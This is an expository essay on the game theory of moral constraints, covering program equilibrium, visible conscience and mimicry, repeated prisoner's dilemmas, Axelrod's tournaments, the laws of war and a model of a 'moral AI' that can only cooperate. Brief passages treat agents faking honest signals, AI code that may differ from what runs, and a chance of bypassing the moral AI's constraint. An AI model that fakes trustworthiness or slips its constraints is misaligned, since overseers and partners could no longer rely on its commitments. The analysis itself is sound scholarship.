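Seeing what someone intends is of limited use if they can change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises this problem for transparent players, and finds conditional strategies more convincing when the task is to design an agent in advance. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated agents as computer programs that can read and run one another, and a program can't change its plan unless someone wrote it to do so.

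Danielson built a working approximation of constrained maximization that cooperates with any program that would cooperate in return, including copies of itself. He also built a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. The table gives the prisoner's dilemma payoff to the program on the left against each opponent.

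| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The unconditional cooperator scores lowest, because opponents can see that it will cooperate even if they defect. The reciprocal cooperator scores highest, but it beats the constrained maximizer only by exploiting unconditional cooperators. Once none of those are left, the two conditional programs score the same. Full visibility therefore favours conditional rules, but not necessarily the more moral of them.

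In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs that read each other's code, where neither side can gain by switching to a different one. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both companies submit this program, each gets 3. If one company submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the company that deviated gets at most 1. The companies can therefore cooperate in a single encounter, with no reputation at stake and no court to enforce the deal.

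The arrangement is fragile, however, because cooperation turns into mutual defection if one program's text has an extra space or a second team writes the same idea in different words. A program can avoid this by running its opponent's code to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, neither may ever finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with no consistent outcome, in which a program designed to copy its opponent's move meets one designed to do the opposite of its opponent's. All of this also assumes that the code on display is the code that will run, which nobody can take for granted with a real AI agent.

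Readable commitments can also support very unequal deals. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) describes a theorem by Kalai and colleagues about players whose commitments can depend on each other's. Under the theorem, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff that player can guarantee itself. For example, two companies' programs could toss a shared coin, with both cooperating on heads and only the second cooperating on tails. The first company averages 4 and the second 1.5, but the second has no reason to withdraw, because it would get 1 if it submitted a different program.

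### Conscience and its imitators

People cannot show each other their code, but the economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that emotions partly serve the same purpose. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a motive to be honest even when nobody would catch her. If her feelings show in her face or voice in ways that are hard to fake, others can pick her out as a safe partner.

Frank did not expect everyone to become honest, because looking closely at people takes effort. Suppose a truster can learn for certain whether a trustee is honest, at a cost of 0.2. If h is the share of trustees who are honest, checking brings 0.8 + 2h on average, paying without checking brings 3h, and refusing brings 1. Checking is therefore the best choice when between 10 and 80 per cent of trustees are honest. In that range cheats earn 1 and become rarer. Above 80 per cent, trusters pay without checking,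 so cheats earn 5 and multiply. The honest share settles at 80 per cent, with half of the trusters checking and both types of trustee earning 3. But if fewer than 10 per cent are honest to begin with, trusters refuse everyone without checking, and honest trustees gain nothing from having a conscience that would be easy to detect.

A more serious problem is that cheats also benefit from looking honest. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have both stressed that explanations of this kind depend heavily on preferences being visible. Mimics, like Hendrycks's flexible agents, earn 2 more per deal than honest trustees, so unless an honest appearance is hard to fake, they will spread until it no longer indicates honesty. A theory that relies on visible conscience therefore has to explain what keeps mimics from faking it.

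At these payoffs, honesty does better than mimicry only if faking costs more than 2 per deal. A cheat who can reuse a disguise is much harder to deter, since a disguise good for a hundred deals must cost more than 200. Volkswagen's emissions software was a reusable disguise that the company could write once and install in millions of cars. A sign gives better protection if a cheat has to pay for it again with each new partner.

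In Heller and Mohlin's (2019) model, preferences evolve together with the mental capacity to send false signals about them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton say in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the strategies that survive in that model depend on how the drawbacks of extra mental capacity compare with its benefits. Making intelligence easier to acquire could therefore weaken the advantage of a visible conscience by making deception easier, though it might also make people better at catching deception.

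### Which dispositions spread

Economists use the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, to study whether a conscience can survive among people without one. In these models, people act on their preferences, such as a dislike of cheating, but material payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) split the effect of a disposition into direct and indirect parts, which correspond to the option loss and the response effect. A slight departure from self-interest hardly lowers the payoff directly, because it moves a person only a small step away from the best action. Its indirect effect can be much larger. They report that in almost every game, some degree of departure therefore benefits a person if others can see the disposition.

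This is less encouraging for morality than it sounds. A rule against ever lying is more than a slight departure, so the direct harm to whoever follows it may be large. The departure that benefits a player may also be an unpleasant one. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss a game in which two players choose levels of effort, a and b. The first player's payoff is a(κb + 10 − a), and the second's is b(κa + 10 − b). A positive κ means each player's effort helps the other. In the standard version of this model, the stable preference gives the other player's payoff a weight of κ/(2 − κ).

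If κ is one half, the weight is one third, and two mildly altruistic players get 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for two egoists. If κ is −1, so that effort hurts the other side, the weight is minus one third, and two spiteful players get 9.4 each, compared with 11.1 for two egoists. Visible spite helps a player because the other backs off, but when both are spiteful, both do worse than egoists would.

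These results assume that only certain kinds of preference can arise. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed any preferences over the outcomes of a two-person game. Roughly, they call an outcome *stable* if the types producing it all earn the same and if, after a few newcomers with any other preferences arrive, behaviour can stay close to what it was while the newcomers earn no more than the existing types. An outcome is *efficient* if no other way of playing, adopted by everyone, would bring a higher average material payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma here, the efficient outcome is for everyone to cooperate and get 3.

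When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, Dekel and colleagues prove that a stable outcome must be efficient. The reason is what Robson called the "secret handshake". Suppose that in a population where everybody defects and gets 1, a few newcomers arrive who defect against the old types but cooperate with each other, which gets them 3. If the newcomers make up 1 per cent of the population, they average 1.02 while the old types get 1, so the newcomers spread. The old types can see them but have no reason to treat them differently.

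When nobody can see preferences, a stable outcome must be a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only his own action. Otherwise, a newcomer who played the most profitable reply would earn more, and the others could not recognize him and treat him differently. Dekel and colleagues also show that every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates does worse, is stable when preferences are hidden. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so people whose conscience is invisible to others cannot displace it.

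Most situations lie between these extremes. Dekel and colleagues find that stable outcomes without randomised choices must still be efficient when visibility is nearly perfect, and must still be Nash equilibria when there is almost no visibility. However, even the slightest visibility can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable.

A population in which everyone defects illustrates the exception. Suppose each newcomer recognises a fellow newcomer only 10 per cent of the time, independently, and cooperates only then. When just one recognises the other, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0, which is still more in total than the 2 they would share by both defecting. Newcomers average 1.29 with each other and 1 with the old types, who get 1 from everyone. Full cooperation is still not stable, because when detection is this poor, a cheat in a trusting population does better than the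 cooperators. Heifetz and colleagues note that under partial visibility the conflict between efficiency and equilibrium can make it hard to find any stable outcome.

Efficiency also depends on the existing types being unable to punish a newcomer for his preferences. Herold and Kuzmics allow preferences that depend on who the other player is. A population could then cooperate half the time with its own members, averaging 2.25, and defect against every outsider. Newcomers with a handshake still cooperate with each other, but nearly everyone they meet defects against them, so they average about 1 and die out. Herold and Kuzmics show that any symmetric outcome better than what players can guarantee themselves can be stable in this way. Visible honesty would not help an outsider in a group that punishes all outsiders.

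DiGiovanni and colleagues raise another objection to the handshake, which is that it takes more mental processing than always defecting. A newcomer has to recognise its own kind, imitate the old types and switch between the two behaviours. When newcomers make up 1 per cent of the population, the handshake gains them only 0.02 per encounter, so a complexity penalty of 0.03 would stop them from invading. In the paper's model of a single game, with these penalties, the only stable strategy is to play the game's ordinary equilibrium without looking at the other player.

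The result changes when the same agents play many different games. Working out a separate response to each game takes a lot of effort, while a general concern for others (or a general spite) can guide behaviour in all of them. In simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, populations moved towards such preferences once the penalty for game-specific rules was large enough. This suggests that a broad disposition can be an advantage partly because it saves its holder from working out each case afresh. But their model assumes that players know each other's preferences. They defend this assumption partly by citing proofs that, under certain conditions, players who interact repeatedly come to hold accurate beliefs about what the others want.

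## When the parties expect to meet again

If two parties deal with each other repeatedly, neither has to know whether the other has scruples, because each can base its next move on what the other did last time. A builder with no scruples may still point out a crack to a customer who is likely to order another house. Repetition can therefore make honest conduct advantageous, but this does not show that being bound by a rule of honesty is an advantage.

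### How much the next round has to matter

Suppose two selfish companies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Let w be the weight a company gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A company has a low w if it is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon.

Cooperating brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

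w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Two companies without scruples can keep cooperating if the next round matters at least half as much to them as this one. If they are perfectly patient, this requires at least an even chance of another round.

The threshold rises if the companies care about the gap between them. If k is again the weight on the rival's payoff, the threshold is (2 + 3k)/(4 + k). This is one half when k is 0, about 0.78 when k is 0.5, and 1 when k is 1. If w is the chance of another round, the companies must expect at least 2 rounds when k is 0 and 4.5 when k is 0.5. When k is 1, no finite number is enough, which fits the earlier finding that parties who care only about the gap are in a zero-sum game.

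The *folk theorem* generalises the calculation. Roughly, it holds that if players are patient enough and no round is known to be the last, an equilibrium can yield any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets more than the amount it can guarantee itself, which here is 1. The theorem proves only that cooperation is possible, although people sometimes cite it as proof that repetition produces cooperation. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a company gains nothing by cooperating alone.

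Repetition, like readable commitments between programs, can also support very lopsided arrangements. One company could always cooperate while the other cheats every second round, with each ready to defect for good if the other departs from this pattern. If w is at least 0.85, the exploited company does better by accepting this arrangement than by ending it. A company that clearly would not accept such terms might get better ones, much as the responders in the bargaining experiment did by announcing a minimum.

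### What a rule adds to repeated dealings

If a truster in the trust game never again pays a trustee who has once lost her money, a selfish trustee faces the same choice between 3 in every round and 5 once followed by 1 in every later round, so he delivers if w is at least one half. When w is that high, an honest trustee also delivers and makes 3 per round. His honesty doesn't lower his earnings, because he would have had no reason to cheat, and it doesn't raise them, because the truster would have paid him anyway.

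A visible rule of honesty is worth 2 per round when w is below one half, since a wary truster then pays only the honest trustee. It also adds value when cheating is hard to notice. If the truster discovers a cheat only with probability q, a selfish trustee delivers only if

w ≥ 1/(1 + q).

This is the familiar one half when she notices every time, two thirds when she notices half the time, and 0.91 when she notices one time in ten. Two people who expect to do business for years may therefore still need conscience for the parts of the work that neither can inspect.

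In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule can make up for one side's impatience. Suppose one company has a w of 0.6 and the other a w of 0.4. Cooperating averages 3 and cheating averages 5 − 4w, which is 2.6 for the patient company and 3.4 for the impatient one. The patient company therefore expects its partner to cheat, and both end up with 1. If the impatient company has a visible rule against cheating first, but will still stop cooperating with a partner that cheats, both can cooperate and get 3. The same rule brought its holder 0 in a single round, but here repetition already gives the other company a reason to cooperate.

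### When everyone knows which round is the last

The threat of losing future business fails when both parties know which round is last. In the last of ten rounds, a selfish trustee has no future business to protect, so he would keep the money, and the truster doesn't pay. Both know this in the ninth round, so good conduct then cannot win the trustee any business in the tenth, and the truster doesn't pay in the ninth either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, so the selfish trustee ends up with 10 in total, compared with 30 for a visibly honest one.

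If the truster is instead credulous and pays until someone cheats her, a selfish trustee delivers nine times and keeps the money in the tenth round, making 32 to the honest trustee's 30. In ten separate deals with credulous strangers, the honest trustee would have made 20 less than the selfish one. Repetition cuts that gap to 2 because the selfish trustee waits until the last round to cheat.

In practice, people often cooperate for much of a game with a fixed number of rounds. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) explained why in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose I am selfish, but you think there is a small chance that I can play only *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If I defect while you are cooperating, you will know I am selfish, and by backward induction we will both defect until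 the end. So while enough rounds remain, I do better to behave as a tit-for-tat player would.

At the payoffs used here, their proof shows that the selfish player keeps up the pretence as long as more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. If δ is 5 per cent, the threshold is 122 rounds. They describe such bounds as loose, so the pretence may last much longer. The number of rounds in which anyone defects also has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length, so a very long game is almost entirely cooperative.

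Cooperation survives even if you know I am selfish, provided I am not sure that you know. I still pretend otherwise, and you go along with it because it benefits you too. Cooperation collapses only when my selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that we both know it, both know that we know it, and so on.

This makes a few people with a real rule very useful to everyone else, but it does little for the people who hold the rule. A selfish player gets the same trust as a genuine tit-for-tat player and can also cheat near the end. The kind of rule matters too. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. If both sides might be like this, long cooperation is one equilibrium, but mutual defection is another. If one side might instead be a tit-for-tat player, long cooperation is guaranteed, because the other side can always start it by cooperating.

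In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this model directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible again, even if the number of rounds is only very slightly short of common knowledge.

### Rules against hitting back

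All of this depends on the victim being willing to stop cooperating. If a company's rule forbids it from ever defecting, even against a cheat, a selfish partner who knows this will take 5 in every round and leave it with 0. The rule lowered the company's payoff by only 1 in a single prisoner's dilemma, but between patient companies it lowers it by 3 in every round, because a company free to retaliate could have had lasting cooperation.

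Such a company should keep quiet about its rule. A partner who thinks retaliation has probability r will cooperate if r × w is at least one half. When w is 0.9, the partner will cooperate if it thinks retaliation is at least about 56 per cent likely, so a pacifist can be safe in a group that strangers expect to retaliate.

Kindness can weaken punishment even when it doesn't forbid it. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, worked out the effect for players who threaten to defect permanently after a betrayal. One of their examples uses payoffs exactly double those used here, which doesn't change the thresholds.

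Let α be the weight an altruist puts on the other player's payoff. Facing a defector, he values defecting in return at 1 + α and continuing to cooperate at 5α. If α is above one quarter, he prefers to keep cooperating even though the other player is exploiting him, so his threat to defect is not credible. But when he faces no threat of retaliation himself, he will cooperate with a cooperator only if α is at least two thirds.

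| Weight on the other's payoff (α) | Would punish a cheat? | Can two such players cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | If w is at least 1/2 |
| 1/4 | Yes, just | If w is at least 1/3 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | No | No, however patient they are |
| 2/3 or more | No | Yes, even in a single round |

Mild altruism helps sustain cooperation because it makes cheating less attractive without weakening the threat of punishment. Moderate altruists do worse than egoists because they are still selfish enough to cheat but are too kind to punish others for it. Alger and Weibull considered only the threat of permanent defection, so moderate altruists might still be able to cooperate under some other arrangement.

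They also considered "moralists", who give weight to what would happen if the other player acted as they do. They write that moralists of any degree can cooperate in games like this one, but their own conditions imply an exception at these payoffs too: a moralist who gives this a weight between one third and one half would neither punish a cheat nor resist cheating.

Altruism can make cooperation harder even when the threat remains believable. In Bernheim and Stark's example, two people share goods repeatedly, and selfish people can cooperate if w is at least about 0.25. Alger and Weibull calculate that putting a weight of only one ninth on the other's payoff raises the required w by 40 per cent, because people who care about each other suffer less after cooperation breaks down.

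### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first tournament, each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, had the highest average score, 504 points a match. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament without telling entrants how long the matches would be. Tit for tat won again, in a field of 63 strategies.

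Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. This comes close to a moral rule that forbids starting harm but allows retaliation. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice. The lowest-scoring of them averaged 472 points, compared with 401 for the best of the others.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after its opponent does. It won by doing well with many partners. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the first tournament by the number of opponents each program had beaten. Tit for tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most wins, 12, had originally come eleventh on points.

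Rapoport and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the programs had played in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat won only 11 per cent of the time, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent. This weakens the case for tit for tat more than the case for niceness, because the eight nice programs together still won 99.7 per cent of these tournaments. They suspect that much larger gains from cheating would also change the result.

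Tit for tat's success also depended on which programs it played against. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. But the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, and Knight and colleagues note that many entrants, having seen the first results, had designed programs to get along with tit for tat. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, tit for tat did not make the top 16. The leaders, many of them produced by machine learning, cooperated with one another and exploited weaker programs. In the earlier *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat never won in 50,000 runs of a tournament with 176 strategies.

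Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another accident can leave them both defecting. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, tit for tat dropped out of the top ten of the original field. In a separate tournament without such errors, a more generous version that sometimes overlooks a defection finished just ahead of tit for tat. So some restraint in retaliating can be an asset, though a rule against all retaliation invites exploitation.

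### Truces and the laws of war

In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod applied the theory to the informal truces of the First World War, drawing on Tony Ashworth's history of trench warfare. On quiet parts of the Western Front, the same units faced each other for long periods and came to avoid doing serious harm. They shelled at predictable times and places, and retaliated when the other side broke the pattern. The truces broke down when commanders ordered raids, which soldiers could not easily fake. The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that this may not have been a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who fired exposed himself to danger and gained little from killing one enemy, so holding fire could have been his best choice even without the prospect of retaliation.

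Better data exist on the formal laws of war. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, covered wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he and his assistants rated how each side treated the other on nine matters, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Of the 947 ratings he reports as based on evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 6 per cent showed frequent major violations, and the rest fell in between.

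Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides had the same compliance rating on a four-level scale in 54 per cent of comparisons, and were within one level of each other in over 90 per cent. Morrow estimates that once one side had committed its first violation, the other had nearly a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. Compliance was best on chemical weapons, which soldiers cannot use unless commanders issue them, and worst on the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can harm. Morrow's explanation is that an army that suffers an atrocity cannot easily tell whether the enemy's government intended it, a problem similar to tit for tat's trouble with accidents.

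There is little sign that states broke the rules of war because the end was near. The daily chance of a first violation fell by more than half within a month of a war's outbreak. Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations began after the first year, and the violator was clearly losing in only one of them. States that stood to gain by breaking a rule seem to have done so early. Perhaps they did not wait for the end because few governments can tell in advance when a war will end.

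Each rating covers a whole war, so the ratings cannot show who provoked whom. Two armies may also behave equally badly because the fighting is bitter rather than because either is retaliating. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton finds Morrow's tests hard to follow and doubts how far they apply today, when most wars are civil wars and nearly every state has ratified the main treaties.

He also recounts Morrow's example from the Second World War, when about 4 per cent of the Western prisoners held by Germany died, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Morrow argues that this was because the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners and showed that they would keep it, while the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial policy is an obvious alternative explanation.

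*Covenants Without the Sword*, a statistical study of interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians, even when both sides had signed. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Morrow also found the worst compliance in the treatment of civilians, who can seldom retaliate.

One-sided restraint was rare in Morrow's data. In most cases where one side behaved well despite frequent major violations by the other, the side that behaved well lacked the means to respond in kind. North Korea, for example, could not bomb the cities of the countries that were bombing its own. Morrow counts only seven cases in which a side chose not to retaliate, all concerning enemy wounded. The two sides' combined compliance was somewhat worse where only one had ratified the relevant treaty than where both or neither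 had. Morrow concludes that unilateral restraint "is not a good thing".

The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* argues that such restraint is in a state's own interest. It cites John McCain, a former prisoner of war, who argued after the attacks of September 2001 that the United States should keep to the Geneva rules even against enemies who did not, partly to preserve its own claim to their protection. Morrow's figures cannot settle whether restraint pays off, because they cover how armies behaved but not whether the more restrained side fared worse in the war or gained from its reputation afterwards.

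## When constrained parties can refuse to deal with exploiters

A company can usually choose whom to trade with, unlike an army, which cannot choose its enemies. People who want to cheat the company can also choose whom to trade with. When a company visibly follows a rule of honesty, trustworthy partners can see that it is safe to deal with, but exploiters can also see that they can safely cheat it.

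In the earlier example, an honest company swaps research results with five conditional cooperators and five defectors. Its known rule against cheating raises its total from 10 to 15, but each defector makes 5 from swapping with it, so other defectors have a reason to seek it out. If they replace conditional cooperators until only two of those remain among its ten partners, the company gets 6, less than the 10 it would get without the rule. The rule is an asset only while conditional cooperators make up more than a third of its partners.

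Suppose the company can turn partners away, and a cancelled swap leaves each side with 1. The company refuses the five defectors and ends up with 20. The defectors end up with 5 in total, the same as if everyone had sent junk. Refusal therefore removes everything they gained from the company's rule, provided the company can identify them.

### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperators can also do well without recognising anybody, if they happen to meet one another more often than chance would bring about. People deal a lot with relatives, neighbours and those who share their school or religion, and such people often share their habits too. Let a be the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector meets one. If a share h of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, cooperators average 3[h + a(1 − h)] and defectors average 1 + 4h(1 − a).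 Cooperators earn more if

a > (1 + h)/(3 + h).

So cooperators' extra chance of meeting their own kind, a, must exceed one third when they are rare and one half when nearly everyone cooperates. The threshold is higher in a cooperative population because a lone defector there meets more people he can exploit. His average payoff is 5 − 4a, the same as that of a cheat in a trusting population whom trusters detect with probability a. If a is 0.4, cooperators spread only until they make up a third of the population.

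In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) asked which preferences survive when nobody can see anyone else's preferences and a rare newcomer meets its own kind with a given probability *a*. They found that a moralist survives if she gives a weight of *a* to what she would earn if the other person acted as she does, and the rest to her actual payoff. This moralist is already maximising what a newcomer would earn, so no newcomer can improve on her behaviour. With random matching, *a* is zero and only self-interest survives.

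At the payoffs used here, the stable moralist never cooperates if a is one quarter or less, cooperates two thirds of the time if a is one half, and always cooperates if a is at least two thirds. An absolute rule of cooperation therefore needs more sorting than the first calculation suggests. Occasional defectors are harder to keep out than constant ones. If a is 0.6, unconditional cooperators average 3. An outright defector among them averages 2.6, but a newcomer who defects one time in six averages about 3.02.

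Alger and Weibull note that in two-player contests where the payoffs always add up to the same amount, a moralist who puts any weight on her actual payoff behaves exactly like an egoist. Sorting does not promote moral conduct in these contests.

### Choosing partners and leaving them

People also sort themselves by choosing partners. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model this by letting any two people leave their current partners if both would be happier together. When everyone can see everyone's preferences, pure selfishness can lose because selfish pairs get stuck in wasteful arrangements. Caring only about the pair's total can also lose. Suppose a job pays 7 to one partner and 1 to whoever does the dirty work, and any other arrangement brings in less than 8 in total. Someone who cares only about the total will keep doing the dirty work.

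Wang and Wu's "morally constrained selfish" type accepts only outcomes with the highest total payoff, and among those she prefers the one that is best for herself. If she is stuck with the worse role, she leaves her partner and finds someone of her own type. The two toss a coin for the roles, so each gets an average payoff of 4. Such types do at least as well as any other type as long as people can recognise them.

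If preferences are hidden, her invitation may attract impostors, and she can fall behind. People of the "parochial" type still do well. They want the highest total for the pair, but get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind. This is a rather bleak form of success for morality, and it also assumes that finding a new partner takes no time or effort.

Leaving also punishes a cheat, and a rule against retaliation will usually permit it. A pacifist company that cannot send junk to a cheat can still stop sending him anything. How much this hurts him depends on whether he can find new victims. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that defectors may escape in large populations by moving from partner to partner, but risk isolation in small ones. Suppose a cheat changes partners after every swap and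 ends up with 5 if the new partner hasn't heard about him, or 1 if the partner has and refuses to deal. If a share r of new partners have heard about him, he averages 5 − 4r, so he would do better with the 3 from honest dealing only if word reaches more than half of them.

### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu modelled what happens when constrained parties can neither sort themselves nor leave. In their model, selfish people care only about material payoffs, while conditional cooperators also get a bonus from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see anyone else's type. In their example, the material payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the bonus is 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator. She cooperates if she thinks the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone defects and gets 1.

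Now each person picks one of two AIs to act for her in a single prisoner's dilemma against a random stranger. The "moral AI" can only cooperate. The unconstrained AI cooperates or defects as its user prefers. Before acting, each side sees which AI the other has chosen. When a person with an unconstrained AI faces a moral AI, she cooperates if she is a conditional cooperator, because she knows the moral AI will cooperate, and defects if she is selfish.

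Suppose nobody uses the moral AI yet and one conditional cooperator considers adopting it. If she meets another conditional cooperator, the AI turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, which raises her payoff by 5. If she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, she gains from adopting when 5x > 1 − x, or x > 1/6. Cooperation therefore becomes possible when conditional cooperators make up one sixth of the population instead of one half.

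Some conditional cooperators don't adopt a moral AI. An adopter who meets another adopter gains nothing from her own moral AI, because she would have cooperated with that person anyway. As adoption spreads, the gains shrink, but the risk from selfish people stays the same.

Selfish people never adopt the moral AI. Any advantage it gives them is at least as large for conditional cooperators, who also value cooperation for its own sake, so selfish people would adopt it only if every conditional cooperator already had. But then everyone still using an unconstrained AI would be selfish and would defect regardless, so using the moral AI would not lead anyone else to cooperate. A selfish user would gain by dropping it, earning 5 instead of 3 against moral AIs and 1 instead of 0 against unconstrained ones.

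### How the moral AI loses its users

Ao and Wu then let the type with the higher material payoff become more common. The table applies their formulas to several population shares, counting material payoffs only.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
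| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Selfish people earn more in every row but the last, so the share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth, at which point the last users give up the moral AI and everybody defects again. Without the AI, a population that began with 40 per cent conditional cooperators would have stayed there, because both types would have earned 1. The moral AI brings cooperation for a while but leaves fewer people who want to cooperate. Ao and Wu compare this with Hendrycks's prediction that competition will weed out constrained AIs. Their model produces a similar result for nearly the opposite reason, since people in it want the constraint because it works.

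In material payoff, the moral AI is a handicap to its users in every row where anyone uses it. When 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, its users average 1.2, while users of the unconstrained AI average 1.56. The moral AI's users accept the loss because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and much of the material benefit goes to the people they meet.

Two imperfections change when people stop using the moral AI. If each person sees the other's AI only half the time, the moral AI wins less cooperation, and users abandon it once conditional cooperators fall to one third of the population. Poor visibility therefore protects conditional cooperators by making the moral AI less attractive. An occasional bypass, which leaves the user free to defect, has the opposite effect. With a 10 per cent chance of bypass, the moral AI is still credible and its user gives up slightly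 less, so people keep using it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5 per cent.

### What refusal rescues

In a third extension, either side can refuse to deal after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get an outside payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partners. Everyone earns 3, and the conditional cooperators stop dwindling.

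Other equilibria also exist. If the outside payoff is 0.5, people may carry on as before. When a moral AI's user meets an unconstrained AI, she sees a one-in-six chance that its owner is a conditional cooperator. That chance is worth 1 to her, more than the outside payoff, so she accepts the deal and selfish people continue to exploit her.

Refusal can even do harm where nobody would otherwise have adopted the moral AI. Suppose the outside payoff is the same and 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, who all use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else. They average 0.75 because they spend most of their time without a partner, while the selfish people deal with one another and average 0.95. Ao and Wu prove that in any equilibrium, conditional cooperators at best earn as much as selfish people.

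This depends on random matching, which Ao and Wu keep even here, so a person who declines one partner cannot look for another. If she could, as in Wang and Wu's model, belonging to a small minority would be much less of a disadvantage.

It also matters that the parties in the model meet only once, though repeated encounters alone would not save this AI, because it cannot retaliate. An AI barred only from defecting first could retaliate, and one that could leave would not need to. The model also assumes that human preferences spread according to what people earn through their AIs. That might take generations, while developers replace their AIs every few months, so a moral AI seems less likely to be abandoned through this slow shift in preferences than because its users notice that others cheat them.

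### Customers, staff and rivals

In ordinary markets, customers and staff can leave a dishonest firm for an honest one, but Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, doubts that this is enough to keep firms honest. If one shoemaker hires children and cuts its prices, its rivals' profits fall. Shleifer assumes that owners spend less on ethical conduct when they are poorer, so the rivals lower their standards too, and those with no profit to spare must hire children or close. Customers could refuse to buy, but most of them want cheaper shoes and do not care who made them. Protests work better on a company like Nike, whose brand earns it enough to afford better conduct.

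Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, found that fiercer competition need not lower standards at all. In their model each supplier sets a price and an ethical standard, and cares to some degree about the harm it does as well as about profit. Suppose better conditions for hens cost an egg farmer 10 cents a box, and he values the hens' comfort at 12 cents a box. He will pay for them whether he makes 50 cents a box or 20. When competition is fierce, passing on the cost would lose him more customers, but each lost customer was bringing in less profit. The two effects cancel exactly, and he chooses the standard a at which

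αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side is the value he puts on raising the standard slightly, per box sold. The right side contains the extra cost and the price cut needed to keep customers who prefer the lower standard. The number of rivals appears on neither side.

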